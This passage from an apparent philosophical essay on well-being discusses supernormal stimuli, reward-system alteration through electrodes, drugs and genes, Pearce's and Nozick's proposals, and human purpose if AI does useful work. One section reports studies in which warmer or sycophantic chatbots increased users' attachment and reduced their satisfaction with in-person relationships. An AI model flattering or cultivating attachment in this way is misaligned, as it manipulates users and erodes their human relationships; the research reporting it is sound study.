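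Kirk and colleagues ran a study much like Tinbergen's experiments with artificial eggs. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest version joked, described feelings and claimed to have experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

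People liked the chatbot more as its warmth increased to a moderate level, but the warmest version put them off. Oystercatchers, by contrast, don't seem to be put off by a large egg. Perhaps people respond to friendliness as a sign of something else, such as sincere interest, and become suspicious when a machine overdoes it. Commercial chatbots have been getting warmer, though, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the most appealing level.

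The appeal of warmth also faded. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Each week they reported more sadness when their conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with warmer versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but they felt less understood as the weeks went on.

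Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking". The finding is the best evidence so far that a technology can cause this separation in ordinary people, but their measure of "wanting" is loose. Sadness at parting isn't the same as being drawn to something, and much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People might report similar sadness on the last night of a holiday. The stated wish for more AI companionship is closer to "wanting", but it is an intention, not a behaviour.

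The researchers also classified participants by whether their enjoyment of the AI and their sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen. About 23 per cent came to enjoy it less but felt sadder at parting, while 45 per cent rose on both measures, as they might with a new friend. Some of the 23 per cent would have shown this pattern with any chatbot. Among people who talked to a warm version, about one more in every 23 fell into this group than among those who talked to a cold one.

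A month of warmth left people no better or worse off than a month of coldness on combined measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. Warmth slightly improved their mood during conversations, which a hedonist should count as a benefit. But that benefit shrank over the month, and someone who kept up the habit for years might still be spending time on it after most of the pleasure had gone.

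The loss could be larger if the time would otherwise be spent with other people. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks in 2025, and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and spent less time socialising. The chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The trial couldn't settle which, because it had no group that went without a chatbot, as Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) observe in *Optimising for Flourishing*. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include such a group. For three weeks, some people chatted with Replika, a companion app, while others played word games. The researchers found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

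Flattery may do more harm than companionship. Ruan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues gave people chatbots with different levels of sycophancy for three weeks. People with more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person interactions and were more likely to return to the chatbot. Ruan and colleagues don't say how large these effects were, and most of the reported comparisons are between a flattering chatbot and a neutral one. But this kind of crowding out differs from the lost hour on Facebook, because someone could see her friends as often as before and still enjoy their company less.

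Rayo and Becker's model of happiness may explain this. If people judge each experience against what they have come to expect, then a companion who always agrees raises the standard, and a friend who says "I think you were in the wrong" falls further below it. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the chatbot's flattery will also stop pleasing her once she is used to it, and she will have lost a lasting pleasure for a brief one.

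Even if an AI companion gave exactly the pleasure of a friend's company, people would disagree about whether it was worth as much. Ruan and colleagues list features of human relationships that a chatbot lacks. Friends confide in each other, build up years of shared experience and make sacrifices, such as driving each other to the airport when they hate driving. Applied to a simulated friendship, Nozick's experience machine raises the question of whether these features matter apart from the happiness they bring. For someone housebound, though, the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone. Unlike the pleasure of eating a boiled sweet, the pleasure of feeling understood includes a belief, which is false if the program understands nothing.

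Developers can find out what people respond to and exaggerate it, as Tinbergen did with animals. They commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues point out that warmth is most appealing in such conversations. A company that relied on those ratings would build the warm version that people tire of, and would never learn that people come to like a cooler one.

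### Unnatural things that improve lives

Many unnatural things make life better, so few people would accept living more like foragers. Yet that would be the remedy if novelty itself were the problem.

Cooking, like industrial food processing, softens food so that we can eat it faster, and lets us extract more energy from it. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking made our large brains possible by giving our ancestors more energy for less chewing. Softer food helped people when calories were scarce, but it makes them overeat now that calories are plentiful. So to tell whether a change is harmful, we need to know what people are short of, as well as whether the change makes a natural pleasure easier to get.

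Recorded music resembles a supernormal stimulus more closely. In 1800 even a keen music lover might hear a great symphony only a few times in her life, while a listener today can hear a flawless performance as she washes up. Recording has probably displaced some singing at home, which is a loss because people who sing together use their skills and enjoy each other's company as well as the music. But it has also given people centuries of music from every continent. Easy access hasn't made the pleasure worthless, and people seldom complain that they can't stop listening.

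Medicine can even correct a mismatch between our evolved responses and our surroundings. Pain makes us pull away from anything that cuts us. This response helped our ancestors and is still useful almost everywhere, but it does a patient no good during surgery, so an anaesthetic spares her from it.

Ultra-processed food also has benefits. Rutigliani and colleagues argue that removing it would mean more food poisoning and waste, higher prices and fewer added vitamins, and would make life harder for single parents who depend on quick meals. They oppose dietary advice based on processing alone, and the results of the slow-eating diet support them on that point. That diet was just as ultra-processed as the fast one, but people ate less of it without liking it less. People also came to like the colder chatbots more. In both cases, changing one feature of a new product removed much of the trouble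 without getting rid of the product.

The peach is partly artificial. Growers in China began selecting peaches for larger, fleshier fruit thousands of years ago, and earlier foragers had no peaches like those sold today. By Tinbergen's definition, the modern peach may well be a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of the fruit our taste for sweetness evolved to help us find. It is also nourishing, and most people stop after one or two.

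## What happens to the good life if technology can change the reward system?

Growers have changed the peach, and food companies and programmers have changed much else around us, but people still have the reward system they inherited. The second test of step 5 is to change that system. Doctors already do this in a small way with electrodes and drugs, and a few people are born with genes that make theirs work differently.

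### Electrodes

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was working at McGill University in Montreal, where he had planned to study a part of the brain that controls sleep, as he recalls in an account reposted as HedWeb's *James Olds*. He was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain as it wandered about, and it kept returning to where it had received the last one (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would press a lever to get the current. Some pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest (Macmillan, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*).

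A rat that keeps pressing a lever shows only that it is motivated to press, so Olds's term "pleasure centers" went beyond his evidence. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes in the hypothalamus to make rats eat greedily, and watched their facial reactions to sugar. The current didn't increase the rats' "liking" reactions, and if anything they showed more disgust. So electrodes can increase "wanting" without making anything more pleasant, and Olds's rats may have wanted the stimulation more than they enjoyed it.

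The same doubt applies to the case of a woman described in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank. Doctors had put an electrode in the woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found the current erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She lost interest in her husband and children, her heart went out of rhythm several times, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Frank writes that it felt too good for her to care about anything else. That may be true, but her constant button-pressing is no better evidence of pleasure than an animal's repeated lever-pressing.

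A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When the battery needed changing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts the scores were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales. The next day he asked to go home with a setting that would make him a little happier, and Synofzik refused.

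The current changed this man's mood, since nothing good had happened to him between 2 volts and 4. His scores don't show whether he would have "liked" a peach more. His request could mean that he had begun to "want" the current, as the woman with the button did, or that he had tried two moods and sensibly preferred one.

Synofzik told him that people's moods need room to move both ways so that they can enjoy good events. He and two colleagues later discussed the case in an article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and pointed out that patients don't set their own pacemakers either. Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on how they feel. She is right about the mood of the moment, but the man had felt 4 volts only in a clinic, and he couldn't know whether, after a month of it, he would still open his bills or notice that a friend was in trouble. Synofzik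 and his colleagues didn't think using stimulation to make people happier was necessarily unethical. They objected that nobody had shown it to be good for those people, and that the equipment and surgery cost $70,000 or more.

Doctors who treat severe depression with electrodes disagree about what they are changing. Helen Mayberg stimulates a small area of the cortex that seems to be overactive in depressed people. Her first patient felt a sudden calm, but lost it as soon as the current stopped. Mayberg says she brings patients from minus 10 to 0 by removing something painful, and the rest is up to them. Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates part of the reward system, thinks the core of depression is an inability to feel pleasure. If both treatments work, relieving misery and restoring pleasure may be separate changes, and redesigning the brain could bring about one without the other.

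### Drugs and a rare mutation

Many more people take drugs that weaken their appetites. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In 2017 John Blundell and colleagues reported a trial in which 30 people with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On the drug they ate 24 per cent less when they could eat freely. They felt less hungry, had fewer cravings and lost some of their preference for fatty food. Fewer cravings suggest less "wanting". The change in preference is harder to interpret. Someone may pass over a cream sauce because she would enjoy it less or because she wants it less.

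The trials on alcohol have the same ambiguity. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low-dose semaglutide or a placebo to 48 problem drinkers who weren't trying to cut down. In the laboratory, they served people their favourite drink and offered them money to delay starting it for up to 50 minutes, then let them drink as they liked for two hours. After eight weeks, people on semaglutide drank less in this test than those on the placebo, but they were just as likely to drink something and didn't hold out any longer for the money. In daily life, too, they drank on as many days as the others but had fewer drinks on those days.

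People taking semaglutide seem to have had enough alcohol sooner, much as people do with food that takes longer to chew. If the drug had simply weakened the pull of alcohol, they should have found it easier to take the money and wait, but they didn't. Having enough sooner can't be the whole explanation, though, because their weekly craving scores also fell. The laboratory comparison of how much people drank also included only 25 of them, because the rest had incomplete data.

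A larger trial, reported in Klausen, Justesen and colleagues' *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026), tested a higher dose. It enrolled 108 people with obesity who were seeking help for their drinking, and offered all of them therapy. Over 26 weeks, the share of days on which people drank heavily fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26 with the placebo. Craving also fell further with the drug, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) summary *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking*. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that they couldn't identify their treatment from the click of the pen. Many may have guessed it anyway from nausea and weight loss, which could have affected their reports of craving. This is less likely to explain the fall in drinking, because blood tests supported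 people's own reports, as NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) notes.

Other results are mixed. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial that missed its main target, although heavy drinking days fell. The review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* reports that exenatide, an older drug of the same type, didn't significantly reduce heavy drinking overall. Another review, *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, reports that exenatide did weaken the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens. A response to a cue is closer to "wanting" than to "liking".

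It is unclear whether people on these drugs enjoy alcohol less. The psychiatrist Manassa Hany, interviewed in HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026), believes that they do. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether the benefit comes from changes in reward, from weight loss or from the drug making alcohol unpleasant. Hendershot and colleagues found no significant effect of semaglutide on depression scores, so there was no sign that it had made people's lives less enjoyable in general, though a trial of 48 people could easily miss a small effect.

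These drugs show that altering the reward system can be clearly good for someone. If a man craves whisky that he hardly enjoys and wishes he didn't crave it, he loses nothing of value when the craving fades. Hedonists, desire theorists and perfectionists can all agree that this change is good for him without asking whether his craving was part of human nature.

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, feels little pain without taking any drug. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she had needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Doctors had earlier found severe but painless damage in her hip, and she sometimes noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled it. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she had always been forgetful. The researchers traced her condition to two genetic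 changes that slow the breakdown of anandamide, one of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals.

Cameron's genes lowered her pain and apparently lifted her mood. Injecting anandamide into a hotspot in the accumbens makes rats lick their lips more at sugar, so her genes may also have increased her "liking", but the published case concerns pain and mood. Gabby Gingras, who feels no pain at all, injured herself badly as a small child, but Cameron reached her sixties before doctors realised she was unusual. Her case suggests people can manage with much less suffering than most of us have.

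### Replacing pain with smaller pleasures

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce goes much further and proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering, first in humans and eventually in other animals. In his proposal, people would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

Suppose feelings now range from −10 to +10, and a woman feels +3 when she eats a good peach and −7 when she burns her hand. If Pearce's engineers add 30 points to every feeling, the peach gives her 33 and the burn 23. The burn is still ten points worse, so she can still tell which to avoid. Rayo and Becker's model of happiness supports this part of the proposal, because their forager chooses by comparing feelings and would take the same route if every route felt better by the same amount. Hedonic adaptation wouldn't defeat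 the plan either, because once the woman got used to the change, she would return to a much higher baseline.

The same model assumes that feelings have a ceiling and that people can't detect very small differences between them. If the ceiling stays at +10 and the engineers remove everything below zero, they halve the range. Someone who can feel a difference of half a point would have 20 distinguishable steps instead of 40, and would confuse some options that she can now tell apart. Pearce therefore needs to raise the ceiling as well as the floor. Nobody knows how far the ceiling can be raised in a human brain, and the German patient became anxious again only one volt above his best setting.

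A dip in bliss might also be too easy to ignore. Pain holds our attention, which is useful when a hand is on a hot pan. Pearce could reply that, according to research on reward, the brain produces motivation and pleasure by different means, so engineers might be able to make a burn feel urgent without making it hurt. No one has done this, but it isn't obviously impossible.

A deeper objection is that feelings should match what matters, so it isn't enough to feel worse about worse events. Suppose the woman's brother dies and she drops to 22, the lowest she has ever been. She cancels her holiday and drives to see his widow, yet by our standards she is still having a wonderful day. Many people will think she has understood her loss without feeling it properly. Part of this worry is practical, because someone who has never been miserable may be bad at comforting a person who is, and researchers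 could test that. The rest is a claim about value, that some events deserve misery. A hedonist will reject this claim, but the woman in the earlier example who refused to give up her grief would accept it. Pearce can fairly ask her how much misery a brother's death deserves, and why human brains should happen to produce that amount.

"Wireheading" means changing one's own reward system in order to be always happy. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay on the blog Qualia Computing, accepts that most ways of doing this would leave people like Olds's rats, and proposes a different design. It distinguishes the excitement people get from stimulants, the calm they get from opioids or a massage, and a "spiritual" joy in how they see the world. Its design would rewire the brain so that each kind of pleasure satisfies the desire for it and makes another kind easier to feel. An imaginary couple, Leona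 and Link, work with zest in the morning, grow inventive in the afternoon and relax deeply at night.

The design also requires an accurate picture of the world, which would stop the couple from neglecting food or friends because they hadn't noticed them. But accurate beliefs don't guarantee fitting feelings. Leona's moods seem to follow the clock, so if her brother died at noon, she might know it and still be in a creative mood by three. Under Pearce's gradients, her mood would at least respond to the death.

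### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine that completely separates a person's feelings from the facts of her life. Neuropsychologists would stimulate her brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while in the tank she would believe they were real. She needn't stay out for other people's sake, because they could plug in too. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in, and that our refusal shows that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He thinks we also want to do things, not just seem to do them, and to be a certain kind of person.

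Nozick also imagines a transformation machine, which would turn someone into whatever kind of person she wanted to be. This is closer to Pearce's proposal, since it changes the person and leaves her in the real world. Nozick thinks we wouldn't use it to perfect ourselves and then climb into the tank, and concludes that we want more than good experiences and a good character. But if someone used it to become more cheerful and then went on living with her family, his objections to the tank wouldn't apply.

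Experiments have since cast doubt on what the refusal shows. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along by mistake, and could either stay or return to reality. If people cared greatly about reality, nearly all should have left. But 46 per cent chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, 87 per cent when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and half when told that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's offer partly because they prefer the life they already have.

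Dan Weijers tried to remove that preference in a study published in 2014. In his version of Nozick's original question, 84 per cent of respondents refused to plug in. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half of his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was his status quo. The stranger had enjoyed his time in the machine more, and 55 per cent of respondents chose the machine as best for him.

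This is a large shift, and it undermines the argument that nearly everyone's refusal refutes hedonism. It doesn't support hedonism much either, because 45 per cent of people still chose reality for a stranger even though the stranger would enjoy it less. The preference for one's existing life may not be a mere bias. A woman who learns that her husband is an illusion has a reason to ask who is waiting for her outside, but she may also have grown attached to the only home she remembers. G. A. Cohen's defence of keeping valuable things would at least partly excuse that attachment. People's choices are also uncertain evidence about welfare either way, since a parent might stay out of the machine for her children's sake even if she believed she would be better off inside.

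### People who enjoy only counting grass

Changing the reward system could lead someone to take real pleasure in a real activity that the rest of us find pointless, without deceiving them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that the good for this man is counting grass.

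Suppose engineers redesign everyone in a town to be like him. The townspeople used to enjoy peaches, music and each other's company. Now they eat when they need to, work in the mornings to keep the lawns watered, and count blades of grass in the afternoons. A woman who reaches 4,000 by dusk goes to bed delighted. Her grass is real, her total is correct, and she would refuse to change back. According to step 3 of the peach argument, fitting our nature is part of what makes things good for us. To judge her life, defenders of step 3 have to say which nature they mean.

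If the standard is present human nature, she is doing badly, because she has no friends and has stopped caring about nearly everything that humans live for. This agrees with most people's first reaction. But she no longer has that nature, and it is hard to see why it should set the standard for her. Groll and Lott say that a mountain stream is good for a salmon because of how salmon live. A cactus is no worse off without one. A defender might answer that she is still human because ancestry determines species membership. But suppose the engineers build an exact copy of her in a laboratory, with no human ancestors. The two women count side by side and feel the same delight. It would be very odd if one were living badly and the other well just because only one of them has human ancestors.

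If a creature lives well by fulfilling whatever nature it has, both women are living well. But then the engineers can't use that standard to decide what nature to create. People designed to love gravel and people designed to love friendship and music would both flourish by fulfilling their own natures. The standard does rule out self-defeating designs, such as a passion for grass in a desert. It also seems to favour natures that are easy to fulfil. Friends die and instruments take years to learn, while a lawn needs only water, so an engineer who wanted people to fulfil their natures as completely as possible might well design them to love grass.

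A more promising answer would be that the people deciding should use the nature they have now. The townspeople have reason to refuse the treatment because they care about their friends and their music, although after taking it they would have just as good a reason to refuse the antidote. On Street's view, we should expect this if value comes from valuing. This answer guides people before the change, when they need guidance, but it doesn't show that the grass-counters' lives are bad. It therefore supports the selective policy of keeping what we care about, but gives no independent support to step 3.

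Another objection doesn't depend on human nature. Flourishing concerns a whole life, so a woman who spent thirty years married to someone she loved, and then stopped noticing him, has lost something by the standards she held for most of her life. Her husband, if he didn't have the treatment, has lost something too. This is a strong objection to altering existing people, but it barely applies to children who are born loving grass and have never lost anyone.

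### Humans as they are now

Hursthouse remarks that ethics is about humans as they are now, and will be for perhaps not much longer. This appears to base the standard for a good life on today's human nature, but it also lets the standard change if people do. That is plausible when the change is slow and unchosen. If humans gradually came to need less company over ten thousand years, it would be strange to judge them by how sociable we are.

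Deliberate redesign is different, because the engineers are asking what people should become. If Hursthouse judges redesigned people by the nature of present humans, she has to explain why that standard applies to them. If she judges them by their own new nature, whatever the engineers succeed in making will meet the standard. Her four ends don't prevent this. The engineers could make people who stay alive, raise children conscientiously and cooperate well without enjoying any of it, and whose characteristic pleasure is counting grass. These people would serve all four ends: survival, the continuance of the species, the group and characteristic pleasure. Hursthouse also requires people to act on good reasons, and she might say that there is no good reason to count grass. But then her objection to the design would rest on a judgement about reasons, not on human nature.

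Nussbaum could give a firmer answer. Her list of capacities sets several thresholds, the lowest of which is living a human life at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on human nature, having human parents isn't enough to meet even that one. People without play, humour or affection would probably fall short of a fully human life by her standard, whatever their origins. An engineer could use this fixed standard, but we set it by ethical judgement, and the grass-counters, reflecting as carefully as we do, might draw up a different list.

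An objective list theory can avoid the puzzle by saying that friendship and knowledge benefit creatures of any nature. It must then hold that the grass-counter would be better off with a friend who bored her. Reichlin's version doesn't have this problem, because it lists only things that most people want and welcome once they have them. But if the engineers redesigned most people so that they no longer wanted friendship, his list would no longer include it.

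Hedonists judge a life by how much pleasure and pain it contains, so their standard stays the same after any redesign. They can compare a salmon, a human and a grass-counter without asking what is natural for any of them. Hedonism also implies that the engineers should make creatures who enjoy themselves as much as possible. But it follows that if the engineers could make grass as delightful as everything we now enjoy put together, the townspeople would have lost nothing, and if they could make it slightly more delightful, the townspeople would be better off. A hedonist may answer that such people would be fragile, since nobody who cares only about grass will spend her evenings working on a cure for an epidemic. That is a good practical reason to prefer curious and sociable people, but it no longer applies if the engineers can protect the town by other means. Anyone who still thinks that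 something is missing would then need to identify a good other than pleasure.

### Change that nobody chooses

Someone chose the town's design, but Kaj Sotala argues in *Technology will destroy human nature* that competition could change us without anyone wanting the result. He begins with an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman published in 1967. Spiegelman placed RNA from a virus among the raw materials it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh supply. Shorter strands copied themselves faster, so they took over. Sotala says that the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. Spiegelman's paper reported that the RNA lost 83 per cent of the original genome after 74 transfers, each of which allowed many rounds of copying. A strand of about 220 bases came from later work.

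Sotala thinks that much of what we value in ourselves could also disappear. People tell stories, mourn and make jokes partly because those traits helped our ancestors under constraints we still share, such as having separate minds and being unable to rewrite our desires or copy ourselves. If technology loosens these constraints, people who drop traits that no longer give them an advantage may outcompete those who keep them, as blind cave fish outcompeted relatives that used energy on useless eyes. He quotes Nick Bostrom's fear that the fittest workers of the future might do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery".

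The comparison with RNA is weaker than it looks. The virus's genes normally help to make the enzyme that copies it and the coat that carries it into bacteria. Spiegelman supplied the enzyme, so the RNA could be copied without those genes. The shortened strands could no longer infect anything, and they kept multiplying only while someone refilled the tubes. People have no such outside support, so a group that lost its curiosity or its willingness to cooperate would have to compete with groups that still had both. Sotala's argument therefore applies mainly to traits whose function something else has taken over, and to traits that take a lot of resources to maintain.

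Speed also matters, since seventy-four human generations take about two thousand years. And a woman who takes a drug that alters her desires doesn't pass the change on to her children. Both obstacles would disappear if people could copy minds as easily as files, as Sotala imagines. His argument is much stronger for copyable minds than for people who have children in the usual way.

Spiegelman also set the terms of the competition by moving the samples on before slower strands could finish copying. People can change some of the rules they compete under, as they have by limiting working hours and banning drugs in sport. Bostrom suggests a "singleton", a single authority with the power to control evolution across the world, but Sotala expects any attempt to create one to fail. Less ambitious rules might protect a good deal, though only while the strongest competitors followed them.

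One of Sotala's readers commented that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. Richer societies do have more time for music and philosophy than poor ones, but that leisure depends on a surplus. *Wireheading Done Right* warns that competition could eventually use up the surplus and leave the world to "pure replicators", minds that don't care how they or anyone else feels. It proposes that happy people should stay competitive by discovering new states of mind and selling the knowledge. This would work only while some customers cared how they felt, and according to the essay, pure replicators would have no use for the knowledge.

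Sotala describes another way that people could lose their present nature, without competition. Someone has a bad day and adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems a little less repellent, so she adjusts it again. Competition would work against this, because a perfectly satisfied person would be easy to outcompete. It may still be the more realistic danger for individuals, because it doesn't require copied minds or thousands of years, and the German patient had already asked for the first adjustment. Each step looks reasonable to the person taking it, but she judges it with desires that the previous step has altered.

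If competition eventually replaced us with creatures that only copied themselves, a standard that judges each creature by its own nature would count them as flourishing, but a hedonist would first ask whether they felt anything.

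## Would human goods survive if AI did the useful work?

Suppose people keep their current reward systems, AI does all the useful work, and everyone gets a comfortable share of what it produces. This scenario is the last of the three ways in which technology could threaten the goods in step 5 of the peach argument. It leaves out the possibility, which successionists welcome, that AI replaces us. The eater still has her peach. The grower can keep her orchard if she likes, but machines raise better fruit at almost no cost, and nobody would go without if she let her trees die.

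### How much each good depends on need

Sensory pleasure hardly depends on whether people are needed. A peach tastes as sweet whether a person or a machine picked it, and if machines make good peaches cheap, more people can enjoy them.

Play doesn't need a useful result either. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess. But some of play's appeal may depend on what else a person does. A game of cards is a rest after a day's work, and it might feel different to someone who has no work to rest from.

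Friends enjoy each other's company, and automation wouldn't change that. They also lend each other money and help each other move house. If machines did these things, friends would have fewer chances to show they are reliable. Some chances would remain, because people often want a particular person to help them, not just the result. A woman recovering from an operation may have a faultless robot nurse and still want her brother to visit.

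Achievement depends more on need. Gwen Bradford argues in her book *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about a result. The difficulty can survive automation, since the grower could still spend ten years breeding a new peach. But many achievements matter to people mainly because of the result. If an AI could have bred the same peach in an afternoon, the grower's ten years made no difference to what anyone eats.

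Being useful depends most of all on somebody having to do the work. Even workers who are easily replaced are useful today in this sense. If a nurse resigns, the hospital hires another, and the patients may hardly notice, but while she does the nursing she spares someone else from doing it. Once a machine can do it without burdening anyone, she spares nobody, and she loses the share she had in work that people had to do.

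### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that we develop superintelligence safely and use it well. We would then live in what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy, which Calum Chace explains in a review of the book. In shallow redundancy, machines do every paid job better, faster and more cheaply than people. A few jobs might survive because customers want a worker who is conscious or has moral status, but conscious machines could take those too. People could still live well by doing unpaid things they enjoy. Bostrom's remedy is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy the arts, nature, sport and conversation. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds this persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical precedents.

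In deep redundancy, leisure also loses much of its point. Many people exercise to get fit and study to gain knowledge, but Hammerton describes Bostrom's examples of tiny robots that condition our bodies while we sleep and brain editing that installs knowledge without study. If the grower retired and kept three trees to supply her grandchildren, a machine would do that better too.

If AI did the useful work, it would threaten only activities that people do for the sake of something else. A woman who runs only to lower her blood pressure would have no reason to continue once a robot could lower it for her, but a neighbour who runs because she loves it would lose nothing. Most hobbies mix both motives, so AI would weaken people's reasons for many of them without making them pointless.

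Chace doubts that such a "solved world" will ever arrive, because every problem we have solved so far has revealed new ones. New problems may well keep appearing, but they would keep people useful only if people were better than machines at solving them.

### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom proposes what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. The innermost is pleasure, which redesigned reward systems could make far more intense. The second is the quality of experience, because people with sharper minds could find more in a landscape or in quantum physics. The other three are activities people value for their own sake, purposes they create artificially, and ties to other people and their traditions.

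Even without any redesign, small pleasures might last. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, quotes Bostrom's example of a cup of tea. Someone can exhaust what interests her in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. This fits what we know about adaptation. Thirst returns every day, so a drink can keep pleasing her, but she tends to stop noticing a permanent improvement in her circumstances.

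The defence that helps the grower most is based on her ties to other people. Chace reports Bostrom's worry that robots could be better parents than we are, and that raising children would fill only a small part of a very long life. But Bostrom told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that relationships are among the likelier sources of a purpose that survives. If a robot secretly replaced a father and no one could tell, his child would still have lost her relationship with him. Some people will deny that an unnoticed loss is a loss, as hedonists do when they discuss Nozick's experience machine. For everyone else, G. A. Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things applies fully, because the child loves this particular man rather than whoever would be the best father.

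Rituals and promises work similarly. In Alexander's summary of Bostrom, a robot can't fast for us on Yom Kippur, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her hope that they will remember her.

Bostrom's artificial purposes are less convincing. In one version, which Alexander finds gimmicky, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then has someone to save from sadness, and the pledger has the satisfaction of giving the climber a purpose. Each is useful only because both agreed to create a problem. Alexander suggests a more natural example, an athlete playing in the World Cup for a country that cares about the result. She can delight or disappoint the fans, who didn't decide to care in order to give her a purpose.

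Someone with loving relatives, good tea and a local football team could have a very pleasant life and still ask whether it had a point. Bostrom discusses this question using the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning. As Hammerton explains the theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are redundant can't meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which people in his utopia could do better than we can.

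Appreciation would probably be enough for some people. We don't usually think that a man who loves music but never plays an instrument has an empty life, but he may also have a job and a family that relies on him, so his case doesn't show that appreciation is enough on its own. Hammerton mainly objects that Bostrom suggests intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. This is easy for a hedonist, who values meaning only for the pleasure it brings. Anyone who counts achievement or usefulness as a separate good still has to work out how much of it they would trade for how much joy.

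Alexander replies that most people don't make a unique contribution now. They are "just sort of getting by", and they could go on doing so in utopia. This underrates how useful people are to others while getting by. A bus driver with two children isn't transforming society, but her passengers and children rely on her. Ordinary people could lose that kind of usefulness even if they never had a grand purpose.

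### A life of games

Bernard Suits imagined a world without need in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole most quickly by carrying it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because they make golf possible. In Suits's utopia, machines supply every material thing instantly, and people have also solved their emotional problems and made every scientific discovery. Nothing they do can be necessary, so he concludes that everything worth doing would be a game. A man in utopia who builds a house by hand when a machine could supply one is playing a game, because he has chosen an unnecessary obstacle.

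John Danaher defends a life of this kind in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks we should welcome the end of paid work, since most jobs give employers power over workers and take up too much of people's lives. He is more worried about automation outside work, because it could sever the link between what people do and what happens in the world. One response is to upgrade ourselves with implants and drugs to keep up with machines, but Danaher fears this would preserve the competitive pressure that made work bad. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, which needn't involve computers, where people spend their time on games and other pursuits with low stakes. Players can still develop real skills, make real friends, and actually behave bravely or fairly.

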